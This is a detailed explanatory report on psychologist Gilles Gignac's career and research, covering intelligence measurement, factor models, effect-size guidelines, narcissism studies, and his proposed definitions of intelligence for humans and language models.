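# Gilles E. Gignac: career, intelligence research and the testing of AI systems

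## Who is Gilles Gignac, and how did his career run?

Gilles E. Gignac is a Canadian-born psychologist and an associate professor at the University of Western Australia, in Perth. He studies individual differences, or how and why people differ in abilities, traits and attitudes. Most of his papers concern human intelligence and the tests that measure it, and many researchers outside that field use his guidelines for judging the size of a correlation. People who study AI read him because since 2024 he has studied language models, the systems behind chatbots, much as psychologists study people taking an intelligence test. He asks whether a model that does well on one task tends to do well on others, and whether what the scores measure should be called intelligence.

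### Education and posts

By Gignac's account, he earned a Bachelor of Arts with honours at Laurentian University in Ontario in 1999, under the neuroscientist Michael Persinger. That August he moved to the University of Western Ontario to work with Tony Vernon, an intelligence researcher, and he received his master's degree there in 2001. According to *Gilles E. Gignac*, a short biography on the website of Healthed, an Australian medical-education company, that degree specialised in psychometrics, the theory and practice of measuring mental attributes with tests. He then went to Australia for a doctorate at Swinburne University of Technology under Con Stough. Gignac dates the doctorate to 2004, while citations of the dissertation give 2005, possibly because he submitted the thesis in one year and received the degree in the other.

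Gignac's dissertation dealt with emotional intelligence, roughly the ability to recognise and manage emotions in oneself and others. It examined the Swinburne University Emotional Intelligence Test, a workplace self-report questionnaire in which people describe themselves instead of solving problems. Ekermans (2024) credits the test to Palmer and Stough in *Exploring the Emotional Intelligence construct*, so Gignac was studying a test that his own supervisor had helped to write. He wanted to know how many separate dimensions the answers measured, and whether those dimensions added anything distinctive. He has since asked similar questions about IQ tests and, more recently, about the tests that AI developers use.

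Shortly after submitting the thesis he became a lecturer at Deakin University, and in 2006 he moved to a lectureship at the University of Western Australia. He left for industry in 2007 or 2008 (his account gives both years) and spent about four years at Genos International, a company that sells an emotional intelligence test to employers. He wrote the test's technical manual, published in 2008. CREIO, a consortium for research on emotional intelligence in organisations, names him as the company's research director in an undated contact line in *The Genos Emotional Intelligence Inventory (Genos EI)*. The current version of the test covers behaviour at work, has 42 items and takes about ten minutes. People rate themselves, and colleagues can rate them too. CREIO includes a test on its site only if at least five journal articles or book chapters report data on it, and says that a listing is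 not an endorsement.

In 2012 Gignac returned to what he describes as essentially the same university job, one grade higher, as senior lecturer. He still held that title in August 2018 and has since become associate professor. He leads the university's Individual Differences Lab, which has studied humour, personality and financial literacy as well as intelligence. Gignac has said that he has studied individual differences quite widely, "perhaps to my detriment". One of his doctoral students, Zoe Callis, has examined whether offering "don't know" as an answer in a financial literacy test biases the scores against women, as some evidence suggests.

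### Editorial roles and the journal *Intelligence*

Healthed's undated biography also lists him on the editorial boards of *Intelligence*, the *Journal of Personality*, and *Personality and Individual Differences*. That biography is this report's only source for the memberships.

The missing date matters for *Intelligence* because most of its board resigned. In December 2024 the publisher, Elsevier, announced Samuel Greiff and Dragos Iliescu as the new editors-in-chief. Coyle (2025) writes in *Is the journal Intelligence & Cognitive Abilities necessary?* that Elsevier had not consulted the board and had chosen people without ties to the intelligence research community, and that a mass resignation followed. The psychologist Heiner Rindermann gives a similar account in *The unfortunate appointment process for the editorship of the journal Intelligence*, on the blog mindimage, though he concedes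 that Greiff had once been a co-editor of the journal. Both men were involved in the dispute. Rindermann had protested to Elsevier by email, and Coyle, until then the journal's associate editor, founded a rival journal. Neither mentions Gignac, so it is unclear whether he was on the board at the time and, if so, whether he stayed.

He continued to publish in *Intelligence*, a specialist journal for human intelligence. RePEc, an index of research papers, lists his AI papers from 2024 and 2025, all published there: one on defining intelligence in people and machines, two on language-model scores, and one on acknowledging the use of AI in research. A 2026 paper on consciousness also appeared in the journal. Its regular readers know test theory well but probably know language models less well, so the AI side of his work may have received less scrutiny.

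### How people judge their own intelligence

Gignac's longest-running collaboration outside test theory is with Marcin Zajenkowski, a psychologist at the University of Warsaw. They study the gap between how intelligent people are and how intelligent they think they are. In a study that the University of Western Australia (2018) announced in August 2018, Warsaw undergraduates answered questions about their temper, emotional stability and narcissism, rated their own intelligence on a 25-point scale, and then took an intelligence test. Those who angered easily tended to overrate their intelligence. Gignac argued that some bad temper comes from anxiety and some from grandiose narcissism, which is defined by an inflated self-image, and that the narcissistic kind goes with overestimation. He also speculated that narcissists grow angrier as they notice the gap between their self-image and their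 achievements.

Most research before 2021 had assumed that narcissism leads people to think highly of their own intelligence. Zajenkowski and Gignac tested whether the influence also runs the other way, in a study of 364 Polish adults (some later reports give 361). *Which came first*, an article in the Australian doctors' publication The Medical Republic, describes the procedure. Participants filled in a scale of trait narcissism, meaning narcissism as a lasting disposition, rated their own intelligence, and took an IQ test. The researchers then told each participant at random that they had scored high or low, regardless of their real result. Participants rated their intelligence again and completed a scale of state narcissism, which measures how narcissistic a person feels at that moment. They learned only afterwards that the feedback was fictitious.

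The two published the results as *Telling people they are intelligent correlates with the feeling of narcissistic uniqueness*. People told they were above average rated their intelligence higher than before and scored higher on striving for uniqueness, a part of the narcissism scale that covers feeling special and enjoying one's successes. People told they were below average lowered their self-ratings and showed less state narcissism. Zajenkowski told Science in Poland (*Polish scientists wins Ig Nobel Prize for study on intelligence and narcissism*) that participants with strong narcissistic traits were less affected by the negative feedback, which may mean that narcissism protects people from criticism.

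Participants were randomly assigned their feedback, so the design supports a causal reading, and the word "correlates" in the title is more cautious than necessary. However, praise affected only one subscale, not narcissism as a whole. The Medical Republic describes a single measurement of state narcissism, taken after the feedback. With that design, a difference between the groups cannot by itself show how much praise raised the feeling and how much criticism lowered it. The effect was also temporary, and was found in adults from one country after one message. The researchers suggested that children who constantly hear undeserved praise for their intelligence might become narcissistic, and Gignac repeated the idea to the Australian reporter Jacinta Bowler (2025), in *Ig Nobel Prizes celebrate pizza-eating lizards, drunk bats and garlic-flavoured breast milk*. A single session with adults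 cannot test that. The older assumption that narcissism raises self-rated intelligence has better support. Manis (2022), in *Inducing narcissistic feelings leads people to overestimate their intelligence*, described a study in which researchers induced narcissistic feelings and self-rated intelligence went up, so the influence may well run both ways.

Poland's National Science Centre (2025), which had supported the research with a grant, reported in September 2025 that the research had won the Ig Nobel Prize in psychology. The Ig Nobels, a humorous counterpart to the Nobel Prizes, go to genuine research that makes people laugh and then think. According to Polskie Radio's *Polish psychologist wins Ig Nobel 2025 for study on narcissism and intelligence* (2025), both men attended the ceremony at Boston University on 18 September. The citation honoured them for finding out how narcissists, and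 people in general, react to hearing that they are intelligent. Gignac told Bowler he was so surprised by the news that he asked Zajenkowski whether it was a hoax.

The same pair have also challenged the Dunning-Kruger effect, one of the best-known ideas in popular psychology. This is the supposed tendency of the least able people to overrate themselves the most, on the theory that they lack the skill they would need to notice their mistakes. In the title of their 2020 paper, listed in the citation index CitEc, they say the effect "is (mostly) a statistical artefact". The usual evidence for the effect is a chart in which researchers sort people into four groups by test score and compare each group's average self-estimate with its average score. The bottom group greatly overestimates itself.

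Such a chart can arise even if the bottom group has no special lack of insight into its own ability. A correlation, written r, measures how closely two sets of scores go together, on a scale from −1 through 0 to 1. Height and weight have a positive correlation below 1, because taller people tend to be heavier but some are thin. Suppose that self-estimates and test scores correlate at 0.3, and that both are on a scale where the average is 0 and one standard deviation, a typical distance from the average, is 1. The best straight-line prediction of a person's self-estimate is then r times the test score. For someone who scores −2 on the test, it is 0.3 × −2 = −0.6, which looks like an overestimate of 1.4. For someone who scores +2, it is +0.6, which looks like an equally large underestimate. This is called regression to the mean. Most people, able or not, also rate themselves somewhat above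 average, which shifts all the self-estimates upwards. This produces the famous chart by increasing the error at the bottom and reducing it at the top.

A real Dunning-Kruger effect would require more, for instance that self-estimates follow ability less closely among low scorers than among high ones. But Sorjonen and colleagues argued in *Intelligence* in 2026 that a test that measures ability poorly at the lower end can also produce this pattern. Gignac has not ruled out a real effect altogether. The title of a 2024 paper he wrote alone describes it as having a "negligible influence on a limited segment of the population".

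### The basic terms of intelligence testing

Gignac's work on human and artificial intelligence also relies on correlations. The central finding is that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. The Association for Psychological Science gives the example of verbal ability and mathematics, and Coyle adds spatial ability, memory and speed. When every test in a collection correlates positively with every other, psychologists call the pattern a positive manifold. Some of the correlations could have been negative. For example, if time spent on words came at the expense of numbers, good readers might be poor at arithmetic.

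Even ten tests yield 45 correlations, too many to interpret just by looking at them. Factor analysis explains many correlations by a few underlying dimensions, called factors. Each test has a loading on each factor, a number that shows how strongly the two are related. For ability tests, loadings usually lie between 0 and 1. With only one factor, the correlation between two tests should equal the product of their loadings. The table uses invented loadings, given in brackets, for four tests.

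| | Vocabulary (0.8) | Arithmetic (0.7) | Pattern puzzles (0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (0.7) | 0.56 | | |
| Pattern puzzles (0.6) | 0.48 | 0.42 | |
| Digit memory (0.5) | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

Four loadings reproduce six correlations. An analyst with real data starts from the correlations, looks for the loadings that come closest to reproducing them, and checks how large the misfit is. Squaring a loading gives the share of the differences in a test's scores that goes with the factor, which here is 64% for vocabulary and 25% for digit memory. If a reading test with a loading of 0.7 joined the battery, its correlation with vocabulary should be 0.56. If the data showed 0.75 instead, one factor would not be enough, and the analyst would add a narrower verbal factor that only those two tests share.

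The general factor, or g, is the single dimension that summarises what all the tests in a varied battery share. If you had to guess a stranger's results on ten different mental tests and could ask for one number first, their standing on g would be a good one to ask for. Because g describes differences between people, a group whose members all had identical scores would show no g, however clever they were. Psychologists disagree about whether g also corresponds to one thing in the mind.

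All of these figures depend on reliability, which is how consistent or precise a test score is. Kitchen scales that show 500 grams, then 430, then 560 for the same bag of flour are unreliable, while scales that show 550 every time are reliable even if the bag holds 500. Unreliable tests make correlations look smaller than they are. In classical test theory, the expected observed correlation equals the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities. If the true correlation is 0.6 and the reliabilities are 0.8 and 0.5, a researcher would expect to see about 0.38. A weak correlation between two tests may therefore mean that the abilities they measure are only weakly related, or just that one of the tests is unreliable.

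The Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) model is the standard classification of abilities, based on about a century of factor analyses of ability tests. Its lowest level consists of narrow abilities, such as knowing the meanings of words. Related narrow abilities form broad ones: word knowledge and general information are part of comprehension-knowledge, while solving unfamiliar puzzles is part of fluid reasoning. Most versions put g at the top. To add an ability, researchers must show that its tests correlate with one another and measure something the existing broad abilities do not. Members of Gignac's lab have proposed additions. Dana Walker, one of his doctoral students, studied the ability to process faces, which Gignac considers a serious candidate. *The association between intelligence and financial literacy* (2023), a review in *Intelligence*, raised the possibility of adding financial knowledge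 too, but left the decision to future factor analyses.

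## What has he contributed to research on human intelligence and its statistics?

Since the mid-2000s, Gignac has studied how general ability (g) connects to the tests people take. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll model places g at the top but leaves this question open. How they connect affects how much of an IQ score reflects g and which tests measure it well. He has also defended g against a theory in which it causes nothing. His guidelines for judging the size of a correlation are much more widely read than this work and aren't specific to g.

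### Two models of g

In a higher-order model, g affects test scores only through narrower abilities. Suppose a battery has three verbal tests and three spatial ones. An analyst first finds a verbal factor and a spatial factor, which explain why scores within each set correlate. People who score high on one factor also tend to score high on the other, so the analyst adds g above both to explain why. If the verbal factor loads 0.8 on g and vocabulary loads 0.9 on the verbal factor, vocabulary's loading on g is the product, 0.72.

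In a bifactor model, every test loads directly on g, and some tests also load on a narrower factor that is independent of g. The verbal factor now covers only what the verbal tests share after g is accounted for, so a person who is high on it does better on verbal tests than expected from their general ability.

An analyst can rewrite any higher-order model in bifactor form with a calculation called the Schmid-Leiman transformation. For the three verbal tests, with invented loadings, it gives this:

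| Test | Loading on the verbal factor (higher-order model) | Loading on g | Loading on the verbal factor independent of g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| General information | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Word analogies | 0.7 | 0.56 | 0.42 |

The g loadings are the first column multiplied by 0.8. The last column is the first multiplied by 0.6, the square root of 1 − 0.8². The g loading in every row is therefore four-thirds of the verbal one. This fixed ratio is called the proportionality constraint, and it applies to a higher-order model because all three tests are related to g through the same verbal factor. A bifactor model doesn't have this constraint. If word analogies depended heavily on reasoning and little on specifically verbal ability, their loadings might be 0.7 on g and 0.2 on the verbal factor, which only the bifactor model could reproduce.

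In the title of a 2008 paper, Gignac asked whether g is a "superordinate or breadth factor". A superordinate g, as in the higher-order model, stands above verbal and spatial ability and is more abstract than either. A breadth factor is on the same level as the narrower factors and differs from them only in covering more tests. Gignac wrote that intelligence researchers had overwhelmingly adopted the superordinate view. He argued that they needed a theoretical reason for assuming that g influences test scores only through the narrower abilities.

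The bifactor model usually fits the data better than the higher-order model, in more than 90% of direct comparisons by one count. In a 2016 paper in *Intelligence*, Gignac attributed this to real tests breaking the proportionality constraint. *On the Distortion of Model Fit* (2016) was a comment on his paper in the same journal. According to the comment, Gignac had shown that the higher-order model fits worse the more the data violate the constraint. It also clarified how the misfit depends on the size of the violation in his simulations.

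Better fit is limited evidence for the bifactor model, because the higher-order model is a restricted case of it, so the bifactor model can never fit worse on the raw measure of misfit. The bifactor model can also absorb complications unrelated to g, such as a test that draws on two broad abilities at once. Arthur Jensen, probably the most prominent g theorist of the late twentieth century, was among those who found the model unsatisfactory as an explanation. It is hard to say what a verbal ability unrelated to general ability would be, or how anyone would come to have one. This difficulty matters less when the aim is only to estimate how much of a score is due to g, and Gignac has mostly used the model for that purpose.

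### How much of an IQ score is g?

Omega hierarchical is the share of variance in a battery's total score that is due to the general factor. Gignac did not invent it. R Documentation's *Calculate McDonald's omega estimates of general and total factor saturation*, the manual page for a widely used piece of statistical software, credits the underlying idea to the psychometrician Roderick McDonald. With every test on a scale where its variance is 1, the formula is:

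omega hierarchical = (sum of the g loadings)² ÷ variance of the total score

The variance of the total score has three parts: the numerator, the variance from the narrower factors, and the variance each test shares with no other test, including random error. To calculate each narrower factor's contribution, the analyst adds up its loadings and squares the sum.

If the three spatial tests have the same loadings as the three verbal ones, the six g loadings add up to 3.84, which squared is 14.75. The two narrower factors contribute 1.44² each, or about 4.15 together. The tests' unshared variances add 2.12, bringing the total to about 21. Omega hierarchical is therefore 14.75 ÷ 21, or 0.70. The two narrower factors account for another 0.20, so a conventional reliability coefficient for this battery would be about 0.90. Reading that coefficient as a measure of how well the total score captures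 g would be too optimistic.

Gignac and Marley Watkins applied the method in 2013 to the fourth edition of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale (WAIS-IV), a standard IQ test for adults. Using correlations from the sample used to set the test's norms, they found that a bifactor model fitted better than the conventional alternatives. Omega hierarchical for the full-scale IQ was 0.86, which is high. The test also gives four index scores, for verbal comprehension, perceptual reasoning, working memory and processing speed. The corresponding figure for these, the share of each score that reflects its own narrower factor and not g, ranged from 0.13 to 0.47.

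Clinicians often interpret a person's pattern of index scores, for instance by noting that working memory lags behind verbal comprehension. Gignac and Watkins concluded that such interpretations are probably not justifiable. The index scores are consistent, with conventional reliabilities of 0.90 or more, but much of that consistency comes from g. An index score can therefore be precise and still add little information beyond the full-scale IQ.

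Other researchers used a cruder measure of the general factor, g. Malcolm Ree and two colleagues had recommended the first principal component, the weighted sum of the tests that captures as much of their combined variance as possible. Gignac (2015), in *Estimating the Strength of a General Factor*, objected that this advice rested on rather old work and that the method was not reliably accurate. With the Wechsler tests, for example, the first component is weighted towards the verbal comprehension subtests. It also tends to overstate the strength of g, because it includes variance from any source. In the six-test example, it captures about 59% of the variance in the tests, while g accounts for about 41%.

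### Raven's matrices

In another 2015 paper, Gignac examined a related assumption that psychologists have often made, that Raven's Progressive Matrices is a nearly pure measure of g. Each problem in the test shows a grid of patterns with one piece missing, and the test-taker chooses the piece that completes it. The test needs almost no language, and some studies use it as their only intelligence test.

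Gignac reasoned that a pure measure of g would have an extremely strong relation with g, share nothing further with other tests of fluid reasoning, and have almost no reliable variance of its own. Using bifactor models in three large samples, he found that Raven's met none of these conditions. About 50% of its variance was due to g, which corresponds to a loading of about 0.71. Roughly 10% came from a fluid reasoning factor independent of g, and about 25% was reliable but specific to Raven's. Random error would account for the remaining 15% or so.

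A loading of 0.71 is good but unremarkable, and several ordinary subtests have loadings as high or higher. Gignac had already argued in 2006 that crystallised subtests, which draw on acquired knowledge such as word meanings, are the best indicators of g. As one alternative to Raven's, he suggested four Wechsler subtests that together take about 14 minutes and correlate at 0.93 with g.

His percentages depend partly on which other tests are analysed alongside Raven's. A g derived mainly from verbal tests will make a test of abstract patterns look like a worse measure of g, much as the first principal component does in the Wechsler scales. His broader advice doesn't depend on the exact figures. If a quarter of a test's variance is specific to that test, researchers who use it alone cannot tell whether a result concerns intelligence or a knack for matrix puzzles. Averaging over several different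 tests cancels out most of the specific variance.

### Does g cause anything?

All of this work measures g without showing that g is a real cause. Many g theorists believe that tests correlate because they all depend on g. In 2006, Han van der Maas, a psychologist at the University of Amsterdam, and his colleagues proposed a rival explanation called mutualism, in which abilities start out unrelated and come to correlate because they help each other grow. For example, a child with a good memory picks up more words, and a larger vocabulary makes new material easier to remember.

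A version with two abilities shows how this works. Each person has a separate starting potential for each ability, K₁ and K₂, and across people the two potentials are uncorrelated. Each ability ends up at its own potential plus some help from the other:

x₁ = K₁ + m·x₂ and x₂ = K₂ + m·x₁

Here m is the amount of help. If the potentials have equal variance, the correlation between the two finished abilities is 2m ÷ (1 + m²). When m is 0.2, the correlation is about 0.38, even though nothing in the model resembles g. When many abilities all help one another, every correlation becomes positive and a factor analysis will find a general factor.

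In *Intelligence Is What the Intelligence Test Measures. Seriously* (2014), van der Maas, Kees-Jan Kan and Denny Borsboom argued that if mutualism is right, g is an index with no causal role. It is like a consumer price index, which summarises thousands of prices but doesn't cause them to change. The mutualists also claim that their model explains other findings, including that intelligence in early childhood predicts later intelligence poorly and that the heritability of g rises with age. This breadth is probably the best argument for the theory. The theory also needs no hidden general ability, and the interactions it relies on are plausible.

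If abilities start out uncorrelated and become linked during development, as mutualism proposes, g should be weak in small children and grow stronger with age. Gignac (2014) tested this prediction in *Dynamic mutualism versus g factor theory* by plotting the strength of g, measured by omega hierarchical, across ages 2.5 to 90 in data from 5,200 people. It rose only slightly between 2.5 and about 10. Even that rise may have been an artifact, because the age groups had taken different numbers of subtests and omega hierarchical increases with the length of the battery. Five tests that each load 0.6 on g, with no narrower factors, give a value of 0.74, and ten such tests give 0.85. When Gignac used the average g loading instead, much of the increase disappeared, and perhaps all of it. He concluded that the data did not confirm mutualism, but acknowledged important limitations.

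The result counts against the version of mutualism in which g builds up gradually throughout childhood. It is weaker evidence against a version in which most of the links between abilities form early, because the data start at two and a half, when children already talk and solve simple problems. The study was also cross-sectional, so it compared different people at different ages, whereas mutualism is a claim about how one ability affects the later growth of another in the same person. John McArdle and colleagues had found such effects in 2000 among several abilities, including speed, memory and vocabulary, using data that followed people over the life span.

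In 2016 Gignac tried a different test. If a single g causes the correlations between broad abilities, those abilities should have little in common once the analyst removes g. He argued that if abilities instead help one another develop, as mutualism holds, some associations should remain, because dozens of separate interactions would be unlikely to produce exactly the pattern expected from one common cause. Finding few remaining associations would therefore count against mutualism.

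Van der Maas and Kan replied in *Comment on “Residual group-level factor associations”* (2016) that the main premise of this argument is false, and ran simulations of the mutualism model to show it. They also disputed the claim that g theory is much simpler than mutualism. Gignac responded with a short paper on how to evaluate competing theories. The simulations favour van der Maas and Kan on the narrow question of the premise, because an argument that mutualism must produce a certain pattern fails if the model can run without producing it.

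In 2019, Kan, van der Maas and Stephen Levine compared a g model of the WAIS-IV with a network model, in which tests are linked directly and there is no general factor. The network model fitted better. A model without g can therefore describe the scores well, but scores from a single occasion cannot show whether one ability made another grow. Omega hierarchical is usable under either theory, because a mutualist can accept that 86% of the variance in full-scale IQ lies along one dimension and still deny that the dimension is a cause.

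### How large is a large correlation?

For decades, most psychologists judged whether a correlation was large using guidelines from Jacob Cohen, who suggested in 1988 that correlations of 0.10, 0.30 and 0.50 be treated as small, medium and large. Cohen based these values mainly on his impression of the behavioural sciences and advised using them only when nothing better was available.

In *Effect size guidelines for individual differences researchers* (2016), Gignac and Eva Szodorai proposed an alternative to Cohen's guidelines. They gathered 708 correlations from published meta-analyses, which pool the results of many earlier studies of the same question. A quarter of the correlations were below 0.11, half were below 0.19, and three-quarters were below 0.29. Fewer than 3% were as large as 0.50. More than three-quarters of them therefore fell short of Cohen's standard for a "medium" correlation.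 Gignac and Szodorai recommended calling 0.10 relatively small, 0.20 typical and 0.30 relatively large.

The change matters most when researchers decide how many people to recruit. A study's power is its chance of detecting a correlation that really exists. For a two-sided test at the usual 5% level, the number of people needed for 80% power is approximately:

n = (2.80 ÷ z)² + 3, where z = ½ ln((1 + r) ÷ (1 − r))

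The last column of the table shows the outcome for a researcher who relies on Cohen's "medium" correlation and so recruits 85 people, whatever the true correlation is.

| True correlation | People needed for 80% power | Power with 85 people |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 85 | 80% |
| 0.20 | 194 | 45% |
| 0.10 | 783 | 15% |

If the true correlation is typical for the field, this researcher will miss it more often than not.

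One objection is that no general benchmark can determine whether a correlation matters. *Benchmarks*, a chapter of an online guide to effect sizes, cites a remark by the statistician Gene Glass and two colleagues that, depending on costs and benefits, a huge effect may be poor and a tiny one good. A correlation of 0.10 between a cheap screening question and a later illness could be valuable if millions of people answer the question. A correlation of 0.30 between two tests that are supposed to measure the same ability would be alarmingly low. Some critics go further and see no valid reason to judge an effect's size by what is common in its field, because a slightly less trivial finding would look large in a field full of trivial ones.

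Gignac and Szodorai's wording avoids part of this criticism. They offered the values for use "in the absence of any other information". Their phrase "relatively large" describes a correlation's rank among published ones, not its importance. Readers who shorten the phrase to "large" lose that distinction.

Funder and Ozer (2019), in *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research*, reached similar numbers by a different method, comparing correlations with familiar effects and considering what each would mean in practice. For example, the correlation between taking an antihistamine and getting relief from a runny nose is about 0.11, and that between height and weight is about 0.44. They judged 0.10 to be small for any single event but potentially important as its effects add up, 0.20 to be medium and 0.30 to be large. The agreement is reassuring because their argument is based on practical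 consequences and would still hold if Gignac and Szodorai's collection turned out to be unrepresentative.

Inflation is a more awkward problem for guidelines based on published results. With 85 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.21 to be statistically significant. If the true value is 0.20, every significant positive result will overestimate it, and if journals prefer significant results, meta-analysts will find the overestimates. Funder and Ozer warned that a correlation of 0.40 or more in psychological research is likely to be a gross overestimate. In 2019, Thomas Schäfer and Marcus Schwarz estimated the scale of the problem across psychology. The median effect was equivalent to a correlation of 0.36 in ordinary publications, but 0.16 in studies whose researchers had registered their plans in advance, which makes disappointing results harder to hide.

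The gap can't be applied directly to Gignac and Szodorai's figures, because their median was already 0.19 and preregistered studies may ask different kinds of questions. Measurement error also lowers observed correlations rather than inflating them. If both measures have a reliability of 0.8, a true correlation of 0.25 would be observed as 0.20. But researchers planning a study need to know what they are likely to observe, so inflation is the greater worry for them. If the typical correlation is really 0.16, they need about 304 people for 80% power, rather than the 194 that the 2016 guidelines imply.

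## Why did he turn to AI, and how does he define intelligence in people and machines?

The dispute over mutualism is hard to settle with human subjects because researchers can't change how fast people think and then see whether their test scores correlate more or less strongly. In *Defining intelligence*, Gignac and Szodorai (2024) suggested trying something similar with AI systems, by varying their speed and efficiency and seeing how the correlations between their abilities change. The paper's two stated aims were to point out inconsistencies in how psychologists and computer scientists define intelligence and to propose terms that both could use. Gignac gives no personal reason in the paper for turning to AI.

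Gignac's definition of intelligence predates his published work on machines. It comes from a chapter on conceptualising and measuring intelligence that he wrote for a 2018 handbook of personality and individual differences. In 2023 David Ilić, an independent researcher in Belgrade, released a preprint reporting a strong general factor in the test scores of language models. Gignac and Szodorai cited the preprint in their April 2024 paper, which extended the 2018 definition to machines. That August, Ilić and Gignac published their own factor analysis, *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. They had downloaded the data on 8 March, a month before the definitions paper appeared, so they were probably already working together when it came out.

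### The 2024 definitions

In 1986, Robert Sternberg and Douglas Detterman asked two dozen experts to define intelligence, and each gave a different answer. In 1994, 52 professors signed an editorial that defined it as the ability to reason, plan, solve problems and learn quickly, among other things. Gignac and Szodorai objected that this definition lists examples without giving a concept that covers them. They also found the usual definition of AI circular, because it describes a machine's ability to do tasks that typically require human intelligence but leaves human intelligence undefined.

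They define human intelligence in the abstract as a person's "maximal capacity to achieve a novel goal successfully" using perceptual-cognitive processes, such as attention, vision and hearing. For machines, they keep the wording but replace these processes with computational algorithms. Their operational definition, which specifies what researchers measure, replaces the novel goal with a novel standardised task that has "veridical scoring".

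Maximal capacity means the best someone can do, rather than what they usually do. Some people score high on tests but make little use of the ability in daily life. The correlation between intelligence and people's typical engagement in intellectual activity is only about 0.45. By this definition, a bad answer to a careless prompt doesn't show a language model's maximal capacity.

A task is novel if the person has never encountered it and, ideally, doesn't know what type of question to expect. It is standardised if everyone gets the same instructions and procedures. Veridical scoring means that examiners mark answers by widely agreed, objective criteria. Gignac and Szodorai give the example of a multiple-choice question about the meaning of "ambiguous", where language experts agree on the right option.

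The example raises a difficulty for the novelty condition, because nobody can answer that question without having learned the word. Gignac also regards tests of acquired knowledge as some of the best indicators of g, so he can hardly mean that all the content must be new. He and Szodorai object to specific preparation. People study for an achievement test but mostly pick up vocabulary in passing. This distinction works fairly well for people but is much harder to apply to a language model, because its developers train it on an enormous range of text and may not know which parts resemble a later test.

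### Three rival definitions

The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had defined intelligence as how well an agent can achieve its goals across many different environments. Gignac and Szodorai acknowledged that their own definition is similar. They objected that Legg and Hutter's doesn't require the goals to be novel, doesn't specify maximal capacity, and leaves out the mechanism, so it can't distinguish human thought from computation. They also considered "novel goals" more precise than a wide range of environments.

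The first complaint is the most important because, without a novelty condition, a system could count as intelligent after practising every task in advance. The complaint about mechanism is weaker. Anyone who wants a single definition for all possible agents has good reason to leave the mechanism out, and "computational algorithms" excludes almost nothing that a computer does. Breadth also matters more than Gignac and Szodorai allow. A program that could solve only one narrow kind of new problem would meet their definition to some degree, and they need a separate concept, general intelligence, to account for breadth.

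François Chollet, another AI researcher, defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills, given what it already knew, how much experience it had, and how hard it was to generalise. Gignac and Szodorai replied that learning is only one ability among many. In the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, it falls mainly under learning efficiency, which is one of the broad abilities and a fairly small one. They also pointed to inspection time, the shortest glimpse that lets a person reliably see which of two lines is longer. A typical adult needs about 45 milliseconds. The task requires almost no knowledge or learning, yet people with shorter inspection times tend to do better on complex tests, with a correlation of about −0.50.

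Chollet's definition does address novelty, though, arguably more carefully than theirs. It discounts a skill according to the experience behind it, so practice becomes a matter of degree. *AI's Achilles Heel*, a Scientific American interview about the ARC-AGI test he built, describes how each question teaches a small new skill and then tests it. This is one way to make a task novel without knowing everything the system saw before.

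The third rival definition was Pei Wang's, which described intelligence as an information-processing system's ability to adapt to its environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. Gignac and Szodorai liked the phrase "insufficient knowledge", which implies that nobody trained the system on the problem. They rejected adaptation as too broad. Skin adapts to sunlight by tanning, and birds migrate partly by instinct, but neither is a cognitive ability. The tanning example seems unfair to Wang, whose definition covers only information-processing systems. Migration is a better objection, because a bird does process information and can migrate without much reasoning.

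### Why practice doesn't count

Gignac and Szodorai insist on novelty to separate intelligence from achievement and expertise. Achievement is what a person has made of their potential in a field through teaching or practice. Bar examinations and medical licensing tests measure it. Expertise is exceptional performance from very long practice. Intelligence and academic achievement are related, but they share less than half their variance.

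Digit span, the number of digits a person can repeat after a single presentation, shows how much practice can raise a score. A typical adult manages about seven. William Chase and Anders Ericsson described two college students, DD and SF, who reached 68 and 82 digits after about 250 hours of practice. DD reached 106 after another 350 hours. Many intelligence tests include digit span, so an examiner who didn't know about the training would see these scores as evidence of exceptional ability. But this training doesn't improve other abilities, and often fails to improve even very similar ones. Norris and colleagues found in 2019 that training on digits didn't help people remember letters, and that training on digits shown visually didn't even help with digits presented aloud.

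A little practice can also raise a score, apparently without improving reasoning ability. Bors and Vigneau gave people the 36-problem advanced version of Raven's matrices three times, about 45 days apart. On average, people solved about two more problems at each retest. Lozano and Revuelta later found no evidence that repeated testing taught people the rules behind the problems, and suggested that those who improved had become familiar with the problems' format or look. In an eye-tracking study, Hayes and colleagues attributed the gains largely to better test-taking strategies.

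AI developers went much further than retesting. According to a 2022 review that Gignac and Szodorai cited, developers trained models specifically on matrix puzzles, and the 60 problems in the standard Raven's test were too few for this training. Test questions also leak into training data by accident. In other cases, programmers supplied the strategy. One system could solve the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving blocks between pegs in the right order, but its programmers had built in instructions for organising the problem, whereas people who take the test have to work out a plan themselves.

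Gignac and Szodorai concluded that the evidence supported "artificial achievement and expertise over artificial intelligence", though they called the accomplishments remarkable. They noted that some language models could write coherent stories but were surprisingly weak at working out what a speaker implies, which they took as a further sign that the skills were trained separately.

This argument depends on an analogy between training a model and drilling a student on digits. The students' gains don't count as intelligence because they don't carry over to other tasks. Only data can show whether the same is true of a language model, which learns from text on almost every subject, and Gignac and Szodorai's paper reported no new data. They had a good case against systems trained on matrix puzzles. They also showed that language models' scores were hard to interpret, but not that the models'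 underlying ability was narrow.

### AI metrics

Their practical remedy was "AI metrics", a counterpart to psychometrics for AI systems. The term was already in use, and they treated AI metrics as an emerging discipline that needed better measurement. They wrote that even recent tests seemed to have been designed without awareness of reliability and validity. Validity is whether there is good reason to think a score measures what it is supposed to. Developers also ran the same benchmark under different settings, which can change the results enough to make two systems hard to compare.

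Gignac and Szodorai also wanted new kinds of test. They suggested that a memory factor would at least not be an obvious case of achievement. Few people who wrote about the nature of AI had considered memory span, although a language model has a context window, a limit on how much text it can refer to at once. In March 2024 these windows ranged from 2,048 tokens, or pieces of text, for GPT-3 to 200,000 for Claude 2.1. The comparison with human memory span is loose, because developers choose the size of a context window, whereas a person has to demonstrate their digit span. A test of how well a model uses the text in its window would be a closer match.

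A score should also predict something outside the test, as IQ predicts success at school and work. For AI, they proposed outcomes such as scientific advances and gains in human productivity, but admitted that suitable criteria would be hard to find.

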